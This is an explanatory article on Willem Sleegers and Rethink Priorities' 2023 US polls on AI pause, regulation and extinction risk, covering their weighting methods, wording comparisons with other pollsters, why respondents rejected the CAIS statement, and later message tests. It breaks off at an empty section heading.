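# Willem Sleegers's surveys of public attitudes toward AI risk

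## Who is Willem Sleegers, and how did his team survey opinion on AI?

Willem Sleegers is a Dutch social psychologist who worked as a senior behavioral scientist at Rethink Priorities, a non-profit think tank in the United States. From April 2023, the think tank's survey team polled Americans on whether they wanted artificial intelligence (AI) research paused or regulated, and how likely they thought AI was to cause human extinction. The team also tested how people respond to different descriptions of AI risk, and it runs a recurring survey of the effective altruism (EA) movement, which tries to find and act on the most effective ways to help others. Sleegers is credited on many of the reports about effective altruists and on one of the 2023 AI studies, but not on the two main AI polls.

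Before joining the think tank Rethink Priorities, Sleegers was an assistant professor of social psychology at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, and he kept an affiliation there. At Rethink Priorities he used surveys and experiments to measure attitudes and study how they change, according to *Willem Sleegers*, an undated biography on the site of Faunalytics, a research group that serves animal advocates.

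Sleegers also studied attitude change in an academic project he led with the French psychologist David Vaidis. Cognitive-dissonance theory holds that people who act against their own views feel tension, and usually relieve it by moving their views toward what they did. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) had several laboratories repeat a classic test of this theory, in which participants write an essay against their own position, some with a strong sense of choice and others with little. Attitudes did not change significantly more in the high-choice group than in the low-choice group, which is the key comparison for the theory, although writing against one's position did shift attitudes more than writing a neutral essay. In *When replication fails*, a reply to commentators, Sleegers and his co-authors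 (2024) also criticized the wider field for underpowered studies, which have too few participants to detect the effects being tested.

Sleegers seems to have since left Rethink Priorities, which listed him on its team page in 2025 but no longer did by April 2026. In late 2025 he described himself on Bluesky as a methodologist at Statistics Netherlands, the Dutch national statistics office, and still gave Tilburg as an affiliation. The date of his apparent departure is not public.

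### The think tank and the two documents

Marcus A. Davis and Peter Wildeford founded Rethink Priorities in 2018. Its researchers work on subjects including animal welfare, global health and AI, and they have close ties to effective altruism. Its staff once described it as "an EA research organization" that helps funders and other decision-makers in the movement. The survey team has taken commissions from some of those decision-makers, including the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers charity 80,000 Hours, according to *Testing responses to “effective altruism”, “longtermism”, “existential risk” etc*, the team's funding appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund.

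Many effective altruists consider AI one of the most serious threats to humanity, so the pollster had a stake in the subject. That is a reason to examine the surveys' wording and method closely, but it doesn't prove bias. The team also published results that campaigners would find awkward, such as how few people name AI as the most likely cause of extinction.

Each of the two main polls followed a public document. The April poll followed the pause letter of March 2023 and included a question about such a pause. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, and more than a thousand signatories had asked AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

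The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), another US non-profit, released its statement about two months later. The statement, a single sentence, said that the world should make it a priority to reduce the danger of AI wiping out humanity, "alongside" other large-scale dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. Its signatories included prominent AI researchers and company leaders. Sleegers's team put that sentence to the public in the June poll.

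Polls on the pause letter measure support for a specific action of a specific length, while polls on the CAIS statement measure agreement with a ranking of concerns, not with any policy. Rethink Priorities noted about its own June results that people may agree with the statement but oppose the measures that would follow from it, or support such measures but find the comparison with nuclear war absurd.

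### Who did what

Jamie Elsey and David Moss wrote both polls. Elsey, a psychologist with a doctorate from the University of Amsterdam, had earlier worked on tools for statistical inference, according to Rethink Priorities' *Jamie Elsey*. Moss managed the survey team. For the April poll, Rethink Priorities credits Elsey, Moss and their colleague Will McAuliffe with developing the questionnaire, and Elsey alone with the analysis and charts. For the June poll, it credits only Elsey and Moss, again with Elsey as the analyst. Sleegers is neither credited nor thanked.

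His name does appear on the August 2023 follow-up, which looked at why some people reject the CAIS statement. Rethink Priorities' press release that September, *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023), presented the study as the work of Moss and Sleegers. But according to the study's own credits, Moss wrote the text, Lance Bush sorted the respondents' written answers into themes, Moss then reviewed and coded them a second time, and Sleegers produced the plots. On this record, those plots were his only contribution to the three AI studies of 2023.

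The record may be incomplete. The team was small (Sleegers and Elsey as the two senior behavioral scientists, with Moss above them), and its members may well have commented on each other's questionnaires and code without anyone writing it down. According to Manifund, in the less than two years after Sleegers and Elsey joined, the team completed over 40 substantial projects and more than 50 smaller consultations, and over 80% of the projects were commissioned privately and so mostly unpublished. Even the June poll had three further questions about AI whose answers the team kept back for private analysis. Nobody outside the team can tell how much of the unpublished work on AI was Sleegers's.

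Sleegers has many more public credits for the team's other line of work, its community surveys. Reports on those surveys make up most of his listed forum posts.

### From a paid panel to a national figure

The team recruited respondents through Prolific, an opt-in panel whose members sign up online to take part in studies for money. Because members select themselves, researchers don't know each adult's chance of being included, as they would with a random sample of the country.

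For the June poll, Rethink Priorities paid respondents £0.60 for about four minutes. It advertised the questionnaire only as "A survey about current attitudes" to avoid attracting people with a special interest in AI. The team set no quotas (target numbers) for groups such as men, pensioners or Republicans, so it relied entirely on statistical adjustment afterwards to make the sample resemble the country.

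Before that, the team screened the responses. The June questionnaire contained two attention checks, which are questions that anyone reading properly will get right. One was at the start and the other was among the demographic questions near the end, and respondents had to pass both. Of the 2,503 people who entered the June poll, 2,407 consented, finished and passed, as did 2,444 of 2,523 in April. These losses are small, at about 4% and 3%. Attention checks remove careless answers, but they don't affect who joined the panel.

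The standard remedy for a lopsided sample is weighting, which means counting some answers more than others until the sample matches the population. Here is an invented example. Suppose 1,000 people answer a question about a pause, and 70% of them are under 45. Of the younger group 45% support a pause, and of the older group 60%. The raw figure is then

0.70 × 45% + 0.30 × 60% = 49.5%.

Now suppose that only 45% of the population is under 45. Keep each group's answers as they are and change only the shares:

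0.45 × 45% + 0.55 × 60% = 53.25%.

Weighting has turned a narrow minority into a majority without changing anyone's answers. Each younger respondent now counts as about 0.64 of a person (0.45 divided by 0.70), and each older one as about 1.83. Because the 300 older respondents represent more than half the country, any fluke in their answers affects the result nearly twice as much. By a standard formula (the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights), these 1,000 respondents provide about as much information as 771 would in a sample that needed no correction.

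The arithmetic is easy with one trait but fails with many, because the groups become too small. Six age brackets, five levels of education, two sexes and 51 places (the states plus Washington, D.C.) already make 3,060 combinations, more than the number of people in either poll, even before adding race, income or party. Most combinations would contain one respondent or none. For its main estimates, the team therefore used multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), which models how answers vary with personal traits and then averages the predictions over the population's real mix of those traits.

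Elsey first fitted a regression, a statistical model that predicts a person's answer from their age, sex, race, education, household income, party, region and state, and from the state's Republican vote share in the 2020 presidential election. The June model also let the effect of education vary with age, and the effect of sex vary with race. The regression is called "multilevel" because of how it treats small groups. Suppose only four people in Wyoming answered and all four favored a pause. Based on their answers alone, support in Wyoming would be 100%. A multilevel model also estimates how much states usually differ after accounting for the other traits. With only four answers from Wyoming, it pulls the state's estimate most of the way back toward what similar people said elsewhere. The estimate for a state with 300 respondents would stay much closer to that state's own result.

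Poststratification is the averaging. The team took a table of how many American adults there are of each type, such as white women of a certain age, education and income in Ohio, from the Census Bureau's 2020 American Community Survey. The census does not ask about party, so they filled in the likely party mix of each type with a second model, using the 2020 Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey. The opinion model then predicts an answer for every type, including types that nobody in the sample belongs to, and the national figure is the average of those predictions with each type counted by its size:

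national estimate = Σ (Nⱼ × pⱼ) ÷ Σ Nⱼ,

where Nⱼ is the number of adults of type j and pⱼ is the predicted share of them who support, say, a pause. The second sum in the invented example is this same formula with only two types.

Each result has its own range of uncertainty, so there is no single margin of error for a whole poll. The range accounts for chance in who answered and for uncertainty in the model's estimates. It does not account for any differences between panel members and otherwise similar people who never joined.

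Rethink Priorities cites a good precedent, a 2015 paper by Wang, Rothschild, Goel and Gelman. *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* used MRP to accurately forecast the 2012 presidential election from a sample of Xbox users. Those forecasts could be checked against the election result, but there is no equivalent count of how many Americans want AI paused. Party and past votes also predict voting well, whereas in April the team found that worry about AI varied relatively little across demographic groups. When the measured traits barely predict an answer, adjusting for them barely changes the estimate, which will still reflect any other peculiarities of the panel.

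For the August follow-up, the team recruited 1,101 new people on Prolific and did not weight their responses, so the percentages describe those respondents and not the country as a whole.

### What adjustment cannot repair

In the invented example, the people under 45 who join survey panels might be unusually comfortable with technology, with 45% supporting a pause compared with 55% of people the same age who never join. If panel members are a tiny part of the population, the true national figure would be close to 57.75%. The weighted estimate would still be 53.25%, because weighting corrects the share of young people but relies on the assumption that those in the sample are typical. MRP relies on the same assumption for each of its many types of people. Differences in trust in scientists or curiosity could bias the estimate in the same way, and the team's model included none of these traits.

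Online polls also miss people who never use the internet. Rethink Priorities cites a Pew Research Center estimate that this was about 7% of American adults in 2021. If 50% of everyone else supports a policy, national support must be between 46.5%, if every offline person opposes it, and 53.5%, if they all support it. Offline people will not be unanimous, so the error is likely smaller than 3.5 percentage points. The team is right that offline people's answers would have to be extreme to change a clear result.

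Both polls also asked respondents how often they use the internet. The team could not include this answer in MRP but could include it in ordinary weighting, so they checked their estimates against a second set weighted that way and found little if any difference. For the April poll, they also tested whether people who are seldom online answer differently once age, education, party and other characteristics are held constant. On some questions there were differences, mostly slight but sometimes larger, and in those cases infrequent users tended to be more concerned about AI. If that pattern extends to people who are never online, the polls understate public concern.

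This is somewhat reassuring, but the infrequent internet users in the check had all signed up to a website that pays people to answer questions online. That is unusual for people who are rarely online, so they may not represent people who never use the internet.

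## What did the polls find about a pause, regulation and extinction, and do the figures hold up?

Rethink Priorities estimated that in April 2023, 51% of American adults supported a pause on some kinds of AI research, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know. It also estimated that 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI roughly as the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs and medical devices, while 21% did not. Rethink Priorities produced these estimates by applying multilevel regression and poststratification to responses from 2,444 people.

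More people supported a pause than opposed it in every demographic group the team examined, though men were about one and a half times as likely as women to oppose it. Democrats were more supportive of a regulator than Republicans were, but the team found no such difference over the pause.

Far fewer people expected AI to cause human extinction. 9% thought it at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. When respondents had to pick the most likely cause of extinction from a short list, 4% picked AI, compared with 42% for nuclear war and 8% for a pandemic. In their daily lives, 72% worried only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects, and 48% expected AI to do more good than harm, while 31% expected the reverse.

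Many people therefore wanted a pause without expecting extinction. The oldest adults were the most supportive of a pause, yet belief that AI might cause extinction declined with age. In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, the formal write-up of the April poll, Elsey and Moss (2023) also modeled how answers were related among people with similar demographic traits. People were more likely to support a pause if they expected more harm from AI, worried more about it, or thought extinction within 50 years was more likely. Daily worry was more closely related to a general expectation of harm than to a belief in extinction. Elsey and Moss suggest that people can picture losing a job more easily than the end of humanity.

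In June 2023 the team asked 2,407 adults whether they agreed with the CAIS statement. According to Rethink Priorities, 59% agreed, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral. The team also asked whether people supported or opposed the statement, and randomized which question came first. The answers were similar, with 58% in support and 22% opposed. Adults aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to reject the statement, but most of them still supported it.

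### Three averages from one set of answers

Respondents to the June poll also estimated the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The mean answer was 26%, the median was 15% and the most common answer was about 1%.

These ten invented answers show how all three figures can be right: 0, 1, 1, 1, 10, 20, 30, 47, 70 and 80. The most common answer is 1. The median, the midpoint of the sorted list, falls between 10 and 20, at 15. The answers add up to 260, so the mean is 26. If the last person says 100 instead of 80, the mean rises to 28 and the other two figures don't change. Nobody can answer below zero, so no low answers can offset a minority of very high ones.

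Americans' mean estimate of the risk was 26%, but half gave 15% or less, and about 13% gave exactly zero. A headline saying that Americans put the risk at 26% would therefore be misleading about most Americans. Rethink Priorities recommended showing the whole distribution and warned that people who give a percentage may not firmly grasp what it implies.

The median itself may depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), a roundup of some 28 surveys by a group that studies the future of AI, contrasts the 15% with a median of 1% in another survey. Its author argues that people's real estimate must be far below 15%, because they consider several other dangers greater. That inference holds only if people answer consistently about different dangers, and there is some reason to doubt that they do.

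### How much depends on the wording?

Elsey and Moss modeled their pause question on one from YouGov, a commercial pollster that also uses an opt-in panel. On April 3, YouGov (2023) told 20,810 adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity". It gave no counterargument, and 69% supported a six-month pause. Elsey and Moss wrote that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, and added a short counterargument from others. They thought this more neutral framing might explain why their figure was lower than YouGov's.

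An experiment by YouGov makes that explanation less convincing. From April 7 to 11, YouGov randomly assigned 1,000 adult citizens to one of three versions of the question. Support was 57% when the question included no arguments (Rethink Priorities quotes 58%) and 61% with the original wording. It was 60% with a third version, which added critics' objections that the letter overstated the risks and threatened valuable research. With about 330 people per version, chance alone could produce gaps of around seven percentage points, so the experiment can rule out only a large effect of wording. But even with the critics' objections included, YouGov's figure was nine points above Rethink Priorities' 51%.

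The neutral option in the Rethink Priorities poll doesn't obviously explain the gap either. About 24% of respondents took no side in that poll, compared with about 20% in YouGov's balanced version. Among those who took a side, 67% supported a pause in the Rethink Priorities poll and 75% in YouGov's. The neutral option could explain this difference only if the people who chose it were mostly lukewarm supporters of a pause.

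Support for YouGov's original wording also fell from 69% to 61% between its two April polls. In the second poll, different questions preceded it, and slightly more time had passed since the pause letter. Since support for the same wording differed by eight points at one company within about a week, a nine-point gap between two companies is not very surprising. In all the versions, supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one. The lowest support in AI Impacts' roundup was 49%, for a "legally enforced" pause, with 25% opposed.

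Rethink Priorities found 15 points more support for regulation than Monmouth University (2023), which asked almost the same question about an FDA-style agency in January 2023 and found 55% in favor and 41% opposed. Because the questions were so similar, their wording probably doesn't explain the difference. Monmouth interviewed a random sample of 805 adults by telephone, with a margin of error of 5.7 points, and recorded "don't know" only if people volunteered it. The pause letter also appeared between the two polls, and members of an online panel may be more favorable to regulation. The two polls are not enough to determine which of these factors caused the difference.

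The widest gap concerns whether AI will do more good or harm:

| | More good | About equal | More harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth, January 2023 | 9% | 46% | 41% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 48% | 19% | 31% |

Monmouth described AI to respondents as computers "being able to think for themselves", and asked what would happen if scientists "really were able to develop" it. Elsey and Moss suspect that this description brought hostile machines to mind. Monmouth's respondents may have been picturing a future technology, while Rethink Priorities' respondents could have been thinking of ChatGPT.

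The answer options also differed. Monmouth offered three, so people who leaned only slightly toward good or harm may have chosen "about equal", while Rethink Priorities offered finer gradations. That can explain only part of the gap, because the middle group was 27 points smaller in the Rethink Priorities poll but the group expecting more good was 39 points larger. A panel unusually comfortable with technology may explain some of the rest.

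YouGov's three-way experiment is the only randomized test of wording among these comparisons. In the others, the sample, the date or the answer options changed along with the wording.

### Worry, concern and likelihood

In the same month that Rethink Priorities found little daily worry about AI, YouGov found 46% of Americans very or somewhat concerned that it would end the human race. Both findings can be true because, as Elsey and Moss point out, people who say they are "concerned" may mean that the outcome is probable, that it would be terrible, or that they feel anxious about it. Someone can think extinction is probable or terrible without worrying about it every day. Rethink Priorities also asked about AI's negative effects in general, on respondents' lives and on society, rather than about extinction.

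The polls differ just as much on how likely people think extinction is. YouGov found that 44% of respondents thought AI was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, but its question set no time limit, so they could have been thinking of the distant future. Rethink Priorities' figures were 9% for the next 10 years and 22% for the next 50.

Respondents could pick only one cause of extinction as the most likely, and 4% picked AI. That figure doesn't measure how many people take the danger seriously, since AI could have been everyone's second choice and still scored zero. When YouGov asked people to rate nine possible causes separately, AI ranked fifth in concern, behind nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic and climate change.

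YouGov's poll also contains an inconsistency, which is a reason for caution about all such figures. Before naming any causes, the poll asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Later, 46% were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, and 66% about nuclear weapons doing so. The first figure should be at least as high as the others, because anyone concerned about a particular cause of extinction should also be concerned about extinction. YouGov concluded that mentioning a possible cause makes people more likely to say they are concerned.

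Embarrassment could also distort the answers, since some people may fear looking unhinged if they say they expect extinction, and others may fear looking naive if they say they don't. To check, Rethink Priorities asked respondents to guess how many Americans thought extinction within 10 years at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, somewhat above the 9% who said so themselves. The team could not tell whether respondents were attributing to others a belief they were reluctant to admit or had just guessed badly.

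### Did people have opinions to report?

AI was still new to many respondents in 2023. In January, only 35% of adults told Monmouth University that they had heard a lot about recent developments, and 40% had not heard of products such as ChatGPT. People asked about an unfamiliar subject often make up their minds on the spot. Elsey and Moss called their April results preliminary and said more work was needed to ensure that the questions captured "meaningful attitudes, rather than pseudo-opinions".

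A change of wording should easily shift opinions that people make up on the spot. The balance of opinion on a pause looks fairly stable by that test, although the exact percentage does not. Views on whether AI will do more good or harm look much less settled, since the balance reversed between two polls three months apart.

Repeated questions have produced similar totals. When YouGov (2023) asked again in November about AI ending the human race, 43% chose one of the two most concerned answers, close to April's 46%. Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023), in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, put YouGov's questions on extinction and the pause to 1,099 adults between May and July and got slightly higher figures for both. But stable totals don't prove that individuals have stable views. If everyone answered by tossing a coin, about half would say yes every time. Researchers would have to question the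 same people twice to find out, which neither of Rethink Priorities' 2023 polls did.

Pollsters can reduce guessing by making it easy not to answer. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the pollster Eileen Yam said that her team often offers "Not sure" on AI questions, and that around a fifth of people choose it on some of them. In the April poll, only 9% said they didn't know whether an FDA-style agency should regulate AI, so some of the other 91% were probably guessing.

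Beliefs about extinction seem to have little influence on people's political priorities. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Perhaps some of the 27% thought politicians could do nothing about it. Others may not have held the belief firmly.

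### Does the sponsor's interest show in the results?

AI Impacts notes in its roundup that several sponsors of AI polls, including Rethink Priorities, "may have agendas too". Elsey and Moss write that Rethink Priorities is non-partisan and that no candidate or party committee funds it. That is relevant to party politics but not to the worry about its ties to effective altruism.

Their detailed disclosures are more useful. The team published its methods and answer options, and said it had funded the June poll itself. Outsiders can check the published questions for slant, but not the three the team withheld in June.

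There is decent evidence that the team did not deliberately slant its April questions toward alarm. A slant should have produced more alarmed answers than other pollsters got, but the team's estimate of support for a pause was lower than YouGov's, and its respondents were far more optimistic about AI than Monmouth's. Only the regulation result fits such a slant. The team also concluded from the April poll that there might be "little mass appeal" for more extreme positions on AI risk.

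The June result has had less testing. Rethink Priorities describes showing respondents a counterargument with the pause question but not with the CAIS statement, so the 59% may partly reflect people agreeing with the statement because it sounds responsible.

### What has changed since 2023?

Rethink Priorities asked about daily worry again in Pulse, its large repeated survey of American adults. The wording was nearly the same as in 2023, so comparing the answers gives the best measure of change in the team's own data. Elsey wrote the report on Pulse's second wave.

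| | Not at all worried | Worried a little or not at all | Worried a fair amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 27% | 72% | 21% |
| June 2023 | 24% | 68% | 24% |
| July–September 2024 | 19% | 60% | 27% |
| February–April 2025 | 19% | 56% | 29% |

Worry rose, mostly before the second half of 2024. Rethink Priorities expresses the change as a probability of superiority, the chance that a randomly chosen person in one survey reports more worry than a randomly chosen person in another, with ties counted as half. A figure of 50% would mean no difference. The figure for 2025 was 59% when compared with April 2023, but only 51% when compared with 2024. The team hoped that a third wave later in 2025 would show whether worry was leveling off, but no report on that wave appears to be public.

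In the 2025 wave, about 2,800 respondents also rated statements about AI from −3 (strong disagreement) to +3. A statement about ethical problems such as biased algorithms and privacy violations averaged 1.4, and one about severe dangers averaged 1.2. A different version of the ethics statement, shown to some respondents, put such problems ahead of more speculative harms and averaged 1.0. A call to speed up AI development averaged −0.3. People who agreed with one of the warnings tended to agree with the others. The public does not seem to be split, as some advocates are, over whether to focus on present harms or future catastrophe.

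Other polls that repeat their questions show mixed trends. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and was 52% again in 2026. Gallup (2026), in an annual survey with Bentley University, found that attitudes improved for two years, then worsened in 2026. Semafor reports that nearly four in ten adults in that survey now think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Worry in Pulse rose during part of the period when Gallup found attitudes improving. Perhaps people were finding AI both more useful and more unsettling.

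Some of the most striking figures from 2026 come from questions that differ from those asked in 2023. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September, found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The closest earlier question is from Monmouth's January 2023 poll, in which 55% were at least somewhat worried that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. YouGov's 46% is a poorer comparison because YouGov asked whether AI "will cause" the end of humanity, a stronger claim.

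Quinnipiac also found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, while 34% expected more good. In April 2023, more people had expected good than harm, but the difference may not reflect a change in opinion, because Rethink Priorities had asked about AI's effects in general and let people answer that good and harm would balance out. Similarly, 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, but this is a different proposal from an FDA-style agency.

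Quinnipiac also asked a different question about a pause, with four options for the pace of development. 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47% preferred to slow down. The 30% doesn't show that support for a pause has fallen from 51%, because the new option had no six-month limit and respondents could choose the milder option of slowing down instead.

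Democrats and Republicans have probably moved apart on AI since 2023. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll by AP-NORC, a research center run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. The poll surveyed 2,140 adults from a panel recruited by random sampling, and 64% said AI was developing too quickly, while 8% said too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% said too quickly, compared with 54% of Republicans. Rethink Priorities found no party difference in 2023, but it had asked about a pause rather than the pace of development.

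YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* provides firmer evidence. Between 2023 and 2026, concern about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%.

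## Why do some people reject the extinction warning, and what do message tests show?

About a quarter of Americans disagreed with the CAIS statement in the June 2023 poll. To find out why, the team asked 1,101 new respondents whether they agreed with it, and had them explain their answer briefly in writing. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, the August 2023 study for which Sleegers made the plots, covers the 342 people who disagreed. The team sorted their explanations into themes:

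| Theme | Share of the 342 | Approximate number | Typical argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other priorities | 36% | 123 | Nuclear war, pandemics or climate change matter more |
| Not extinction | 23.4% | 80 | AI will not wipe out humanity |
| Not yet | 21.6% | 74 | AI is not dangerous at present |
| Control | 8.8% | 30 | People program AI and can switch it off |
| Benefits | 8.8% | 30 | AI will do a lot of good |
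| Not capable | 5% | 17 | AI is not intelligent, conscious or independent enough |
| Science fiction | 2.9% | 10 | The fear comes from films |

These percentages are shares of the people who disagreed, not of everyone surveyed. On the EA Forum, Rethink Priorities corrected a reader who thought the study showed that only 23% of people doubted AI could cause extinction. The 80 people in that row are about 7% of the 1,101 surveyed. Even that 7% doesn't measure how many people doubted it, because some may agree with the statement without expecting extinction, and other doubters may have given a different reason for disagreeing.

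The team also counted only what people explicitly wrote, so someone who said AI was nothing to worry about did not count as denying the risk of extinction. One answer could fit several themes, and 7.9% of the objectors both mentioned other priorities and said AI was not yet a threat. All these figures are unweighted.

### What the objectors wrote

Many people in the largest group objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. One wrote that AI was "not nuclear war bad". The statement says that AI risk should be a priority "alongside" those dangers, which could mean that it is equally important, roughly in the same class, or only that it belongs on the list. Someone who rejects the first reading might accept the third.

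But the comparison can't explain the whole group, because many brought up climate change, which the statement doesn't mention. Two commenters on the forum discussed this omission, though neither had any data. One called it probably the statement's biggest problem. The other guessed that including climate change would have put off people on the right, as well as people on the left who thought it diminished the issue.

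People who said that AI was not yet a threat often treated this as reason enough not to prioritize it. One complained that Siri couldn't even take dictation reliably. Another had written a research paper in 1984 about AI destroying humanity, and pointed out that 39 years had passed. That conclusion requires further assumptions, such as that AI won't become dangerous soon, or that there will be time to respond if it does. Rethink Priorities allows that respondents may have made such assumptions without stating them. The objection also depends on what AI could do in 2023, so it may well be less common now.

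Most of those who mentioned control thought a machine can do only what people program it to. One argued that companies clearly control their systems because they have filtered out illegal and sexual content. The team regards many of these answers as misunderstandings that advocates could try to correct. But a few people said AI would be safe as long as it was regulated, which is closer to an argument for AI safety policy than against it. The answers about benefits were also mixed. One respondent thought AI needed to be controlled like nuclear weapons, but disagreed with the statement because AI could improve daily life.

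### The age gap

Among the younger half of the objectors, 43.3% mentioned other priorities, compared with 27.8% of the older half. Rethink Priorities suggests the gap exists because many answers concerned climate change or other progressive causes. If so, this may help explain why adults under 25 were most likely to reject the statement in the June poll.

The team calls the finding exploratory because it came from searching through several groups and themes, not from testing a prediction. The p-value was 0.0027, meaning that if age made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about three times in a thousand. Making many comparisons raises the odds of finding such a gap by chance. For example, if the team compared eight themes by age, sex and race, that would be 24 comparisons. If these were independent and no groups really differed, there would be about a 6% chance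 of at least one result this striking.

The older half were more likely to say that AI would not cause extinction (28.4% against 19.1%, p = 0.048). The same imaginary search would have about a 69% chance of producing at least one result like that. The gap on other priorities is worth testing again, but the gap on whether AI would cause extinction is very weak evidence.

The age gap also affects the overall figure of 36%. The median objector was only 30 years old. If just three in ten objectors nationally were as young as the younger half of this group, the share mentioning other priorities would be

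0.30 × 43.3% + 0.70 × 27.8% ≈ 32%.

By the same calculation about 26% would deny that AI could cause extinction, so other priorities would still come first, but by less.

### Why a list of objections is a poor guide to persuasion

Rethink Priorities' main caution is that people may not know the real reasons for their views. Someone might dislike the statement because it sounds alarmist, and think of climate change only when asked to explain their answer. Others may have several objections and remain just as opposed after the one they wrote down is answered.

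The study also had no comparison group, because the team didn't code the answers of people who agreed with the CAIS statement. A belief that leads people to reject the statement should be more common among those who reject it than among those who agree. That isn't obviously true of the belief that other dangers are greater. In April only 4% of Americans picked AI as the most likely cause of extinction, yet 59% agreed with the statement two months later, so many supporters presumably also thought something else was more likely to kill everyone.

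Even if every stated reason were sincere, the most common objection might not be the best one to answer. About 123 people mentioned other priorities and about 30 mentioned control. If a good reply changed the minds of 5% of the first group and 40% of the second, it would persuade about six people on priorities and twelve on control. Those rates are invented, and the real ones can't be estimated from the study because nobody in it received a reply. To measure such effects, the team recommended experiments like comparing messages with and without the word "extinction", or correcting people's misconceptions and seeing whether their opposition fell.

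### Liking a description

In November 2024 Rethink Priorities published three pilot studies of how people respond to descriptions of effective altruism and the causes it supports. In the first, about 1,400 American adults read short descriptions of eight causes. For each cause, the team randomly showed each person a "moderate" or a "controversial" description, so about 700 people saw each version. Participants then rated how much they would like a movement that promoted giving resources to that cause.

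The moderate description of AI risk was "Ensuring that advanced artificial intelligence is safe, through research and regulation." The controversial one was about working to prevent possible threats from advanced AI, which "could threaten the extinction of humanity".

People generally liked the controversial versions less. The gap was large for factory farming and for the welfare of AI systems that might be conscious, but not apparent for climate change or pandemics. The team puts AI risk in neither group in its discussion, which suggests a gap between the two.

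Whatever its size, that difference can't be attributed to the word "extinction" alone, because only the moderate version promised research and regulation. Also, the controversial description of pandemic work said that pandemics could threaten "the destruction of humanity", and people liked it as much as the milder version. Rethink Priorities suspects that such language about pandemics sounds less alarmist after Covid-19. It plans to test more wordings, because two wordings per cause aren't enough to show which words matter.

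The second pilot surveyed about 2,100 American adults and compared names with descriptions. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" did fairly well as a name, while longtermism, the view that the far future is a key moral priority, did poorly with or without an explanation.

In the third, about 1,200 British adults rated several ideas and causes on a scale from 1 (dislike a great deal) to 7 (like a great deal). AI safety averaged 6.00, global catastrophic risk reduction 5.95, effective giving 5.65 and longtermism 4.75, all above the neutral midpoint of 4. AI safety's probability of superiority was about 78% over longtermism and 61% over effective giving. Because each respondent rated several items, the scores partly reflect comparisons among them.

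Before publishing the results, the team let people bet on six of them on Manifold, a prediction market. The favored answer was wrong for four of the six. Bettors gave a 72% chance that British respondents would prefer effective giving to AI safety.

People can like a description without being persuaded by it. Hardly anyone wants AI to be unsafe, so someone who thinks the danger is tiny can still approve of people working to reduce it. None of the pilots measured whether a description changed anyone's estimate of the risk or support for a policy.

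Sleegers's role in the pilots is uncertain. The funding proposal on Manifund names him, Elsey and Moss as the project team, but the post reporting the results is not on the list of his forum posts. The proposal also cites Will MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, who wrote that in the team's earlier, private message tests, the educated public had reacted about equally well to longtermism and existential risk.

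### Changing an estimate

AI Impacts came closer to measuring persuasion in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. About 570 Americans in four polls estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was, and gave their estimate again.

In the first poll, each argument came with counterarguments. Afterwards, 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. If people had been equally likely to move either way, a split at least this uneven would happen about 1% of the time.

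AI Impacts then removed the counterarguments. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it, and the average rose by about 1.3%. Roughly 100 people moved up and 75 moved down, a split that would happen by chance about 6% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the arguments worked. AI Impacts also compared separate polls instead of randomizing who saw counterarguments, so other differences between the polls could have affected the results. Still, a message tested without opposition could perform differently in a debate.

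One of the eleven arguments was a control. AI Impacts introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it said only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It was the third worst at raising people's estimates, yet they rated it the third most compelling. A high rating is therefore weak evidence that an argument has changed anyone's mind.

The argument from expert opinion was the worst at raising estimates of the risk. This may be a weakness for the CAIS statement, which gave no argument and relied on the standing of its signatories. A reader of the AI Impacts post suggested that the argument may have lowered some respondents' estimates, because it gave 5% as an example of the risk experts saw, while respondents' initial estimates averaged 24%. AI Impacts calls the work "small and scrappy", and with about 45 people per argument in the main poll, the ranking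 could easily change if the poll were repeated.

Initial estimates were substantially lower when people chose from buttons, two of which covered the range below 5%, than when they used a slider. Slider users also changed their answers more often, in both directions, perhaps because it is hard to hit the same number twice.

### Choosing the message most likely to move people to act

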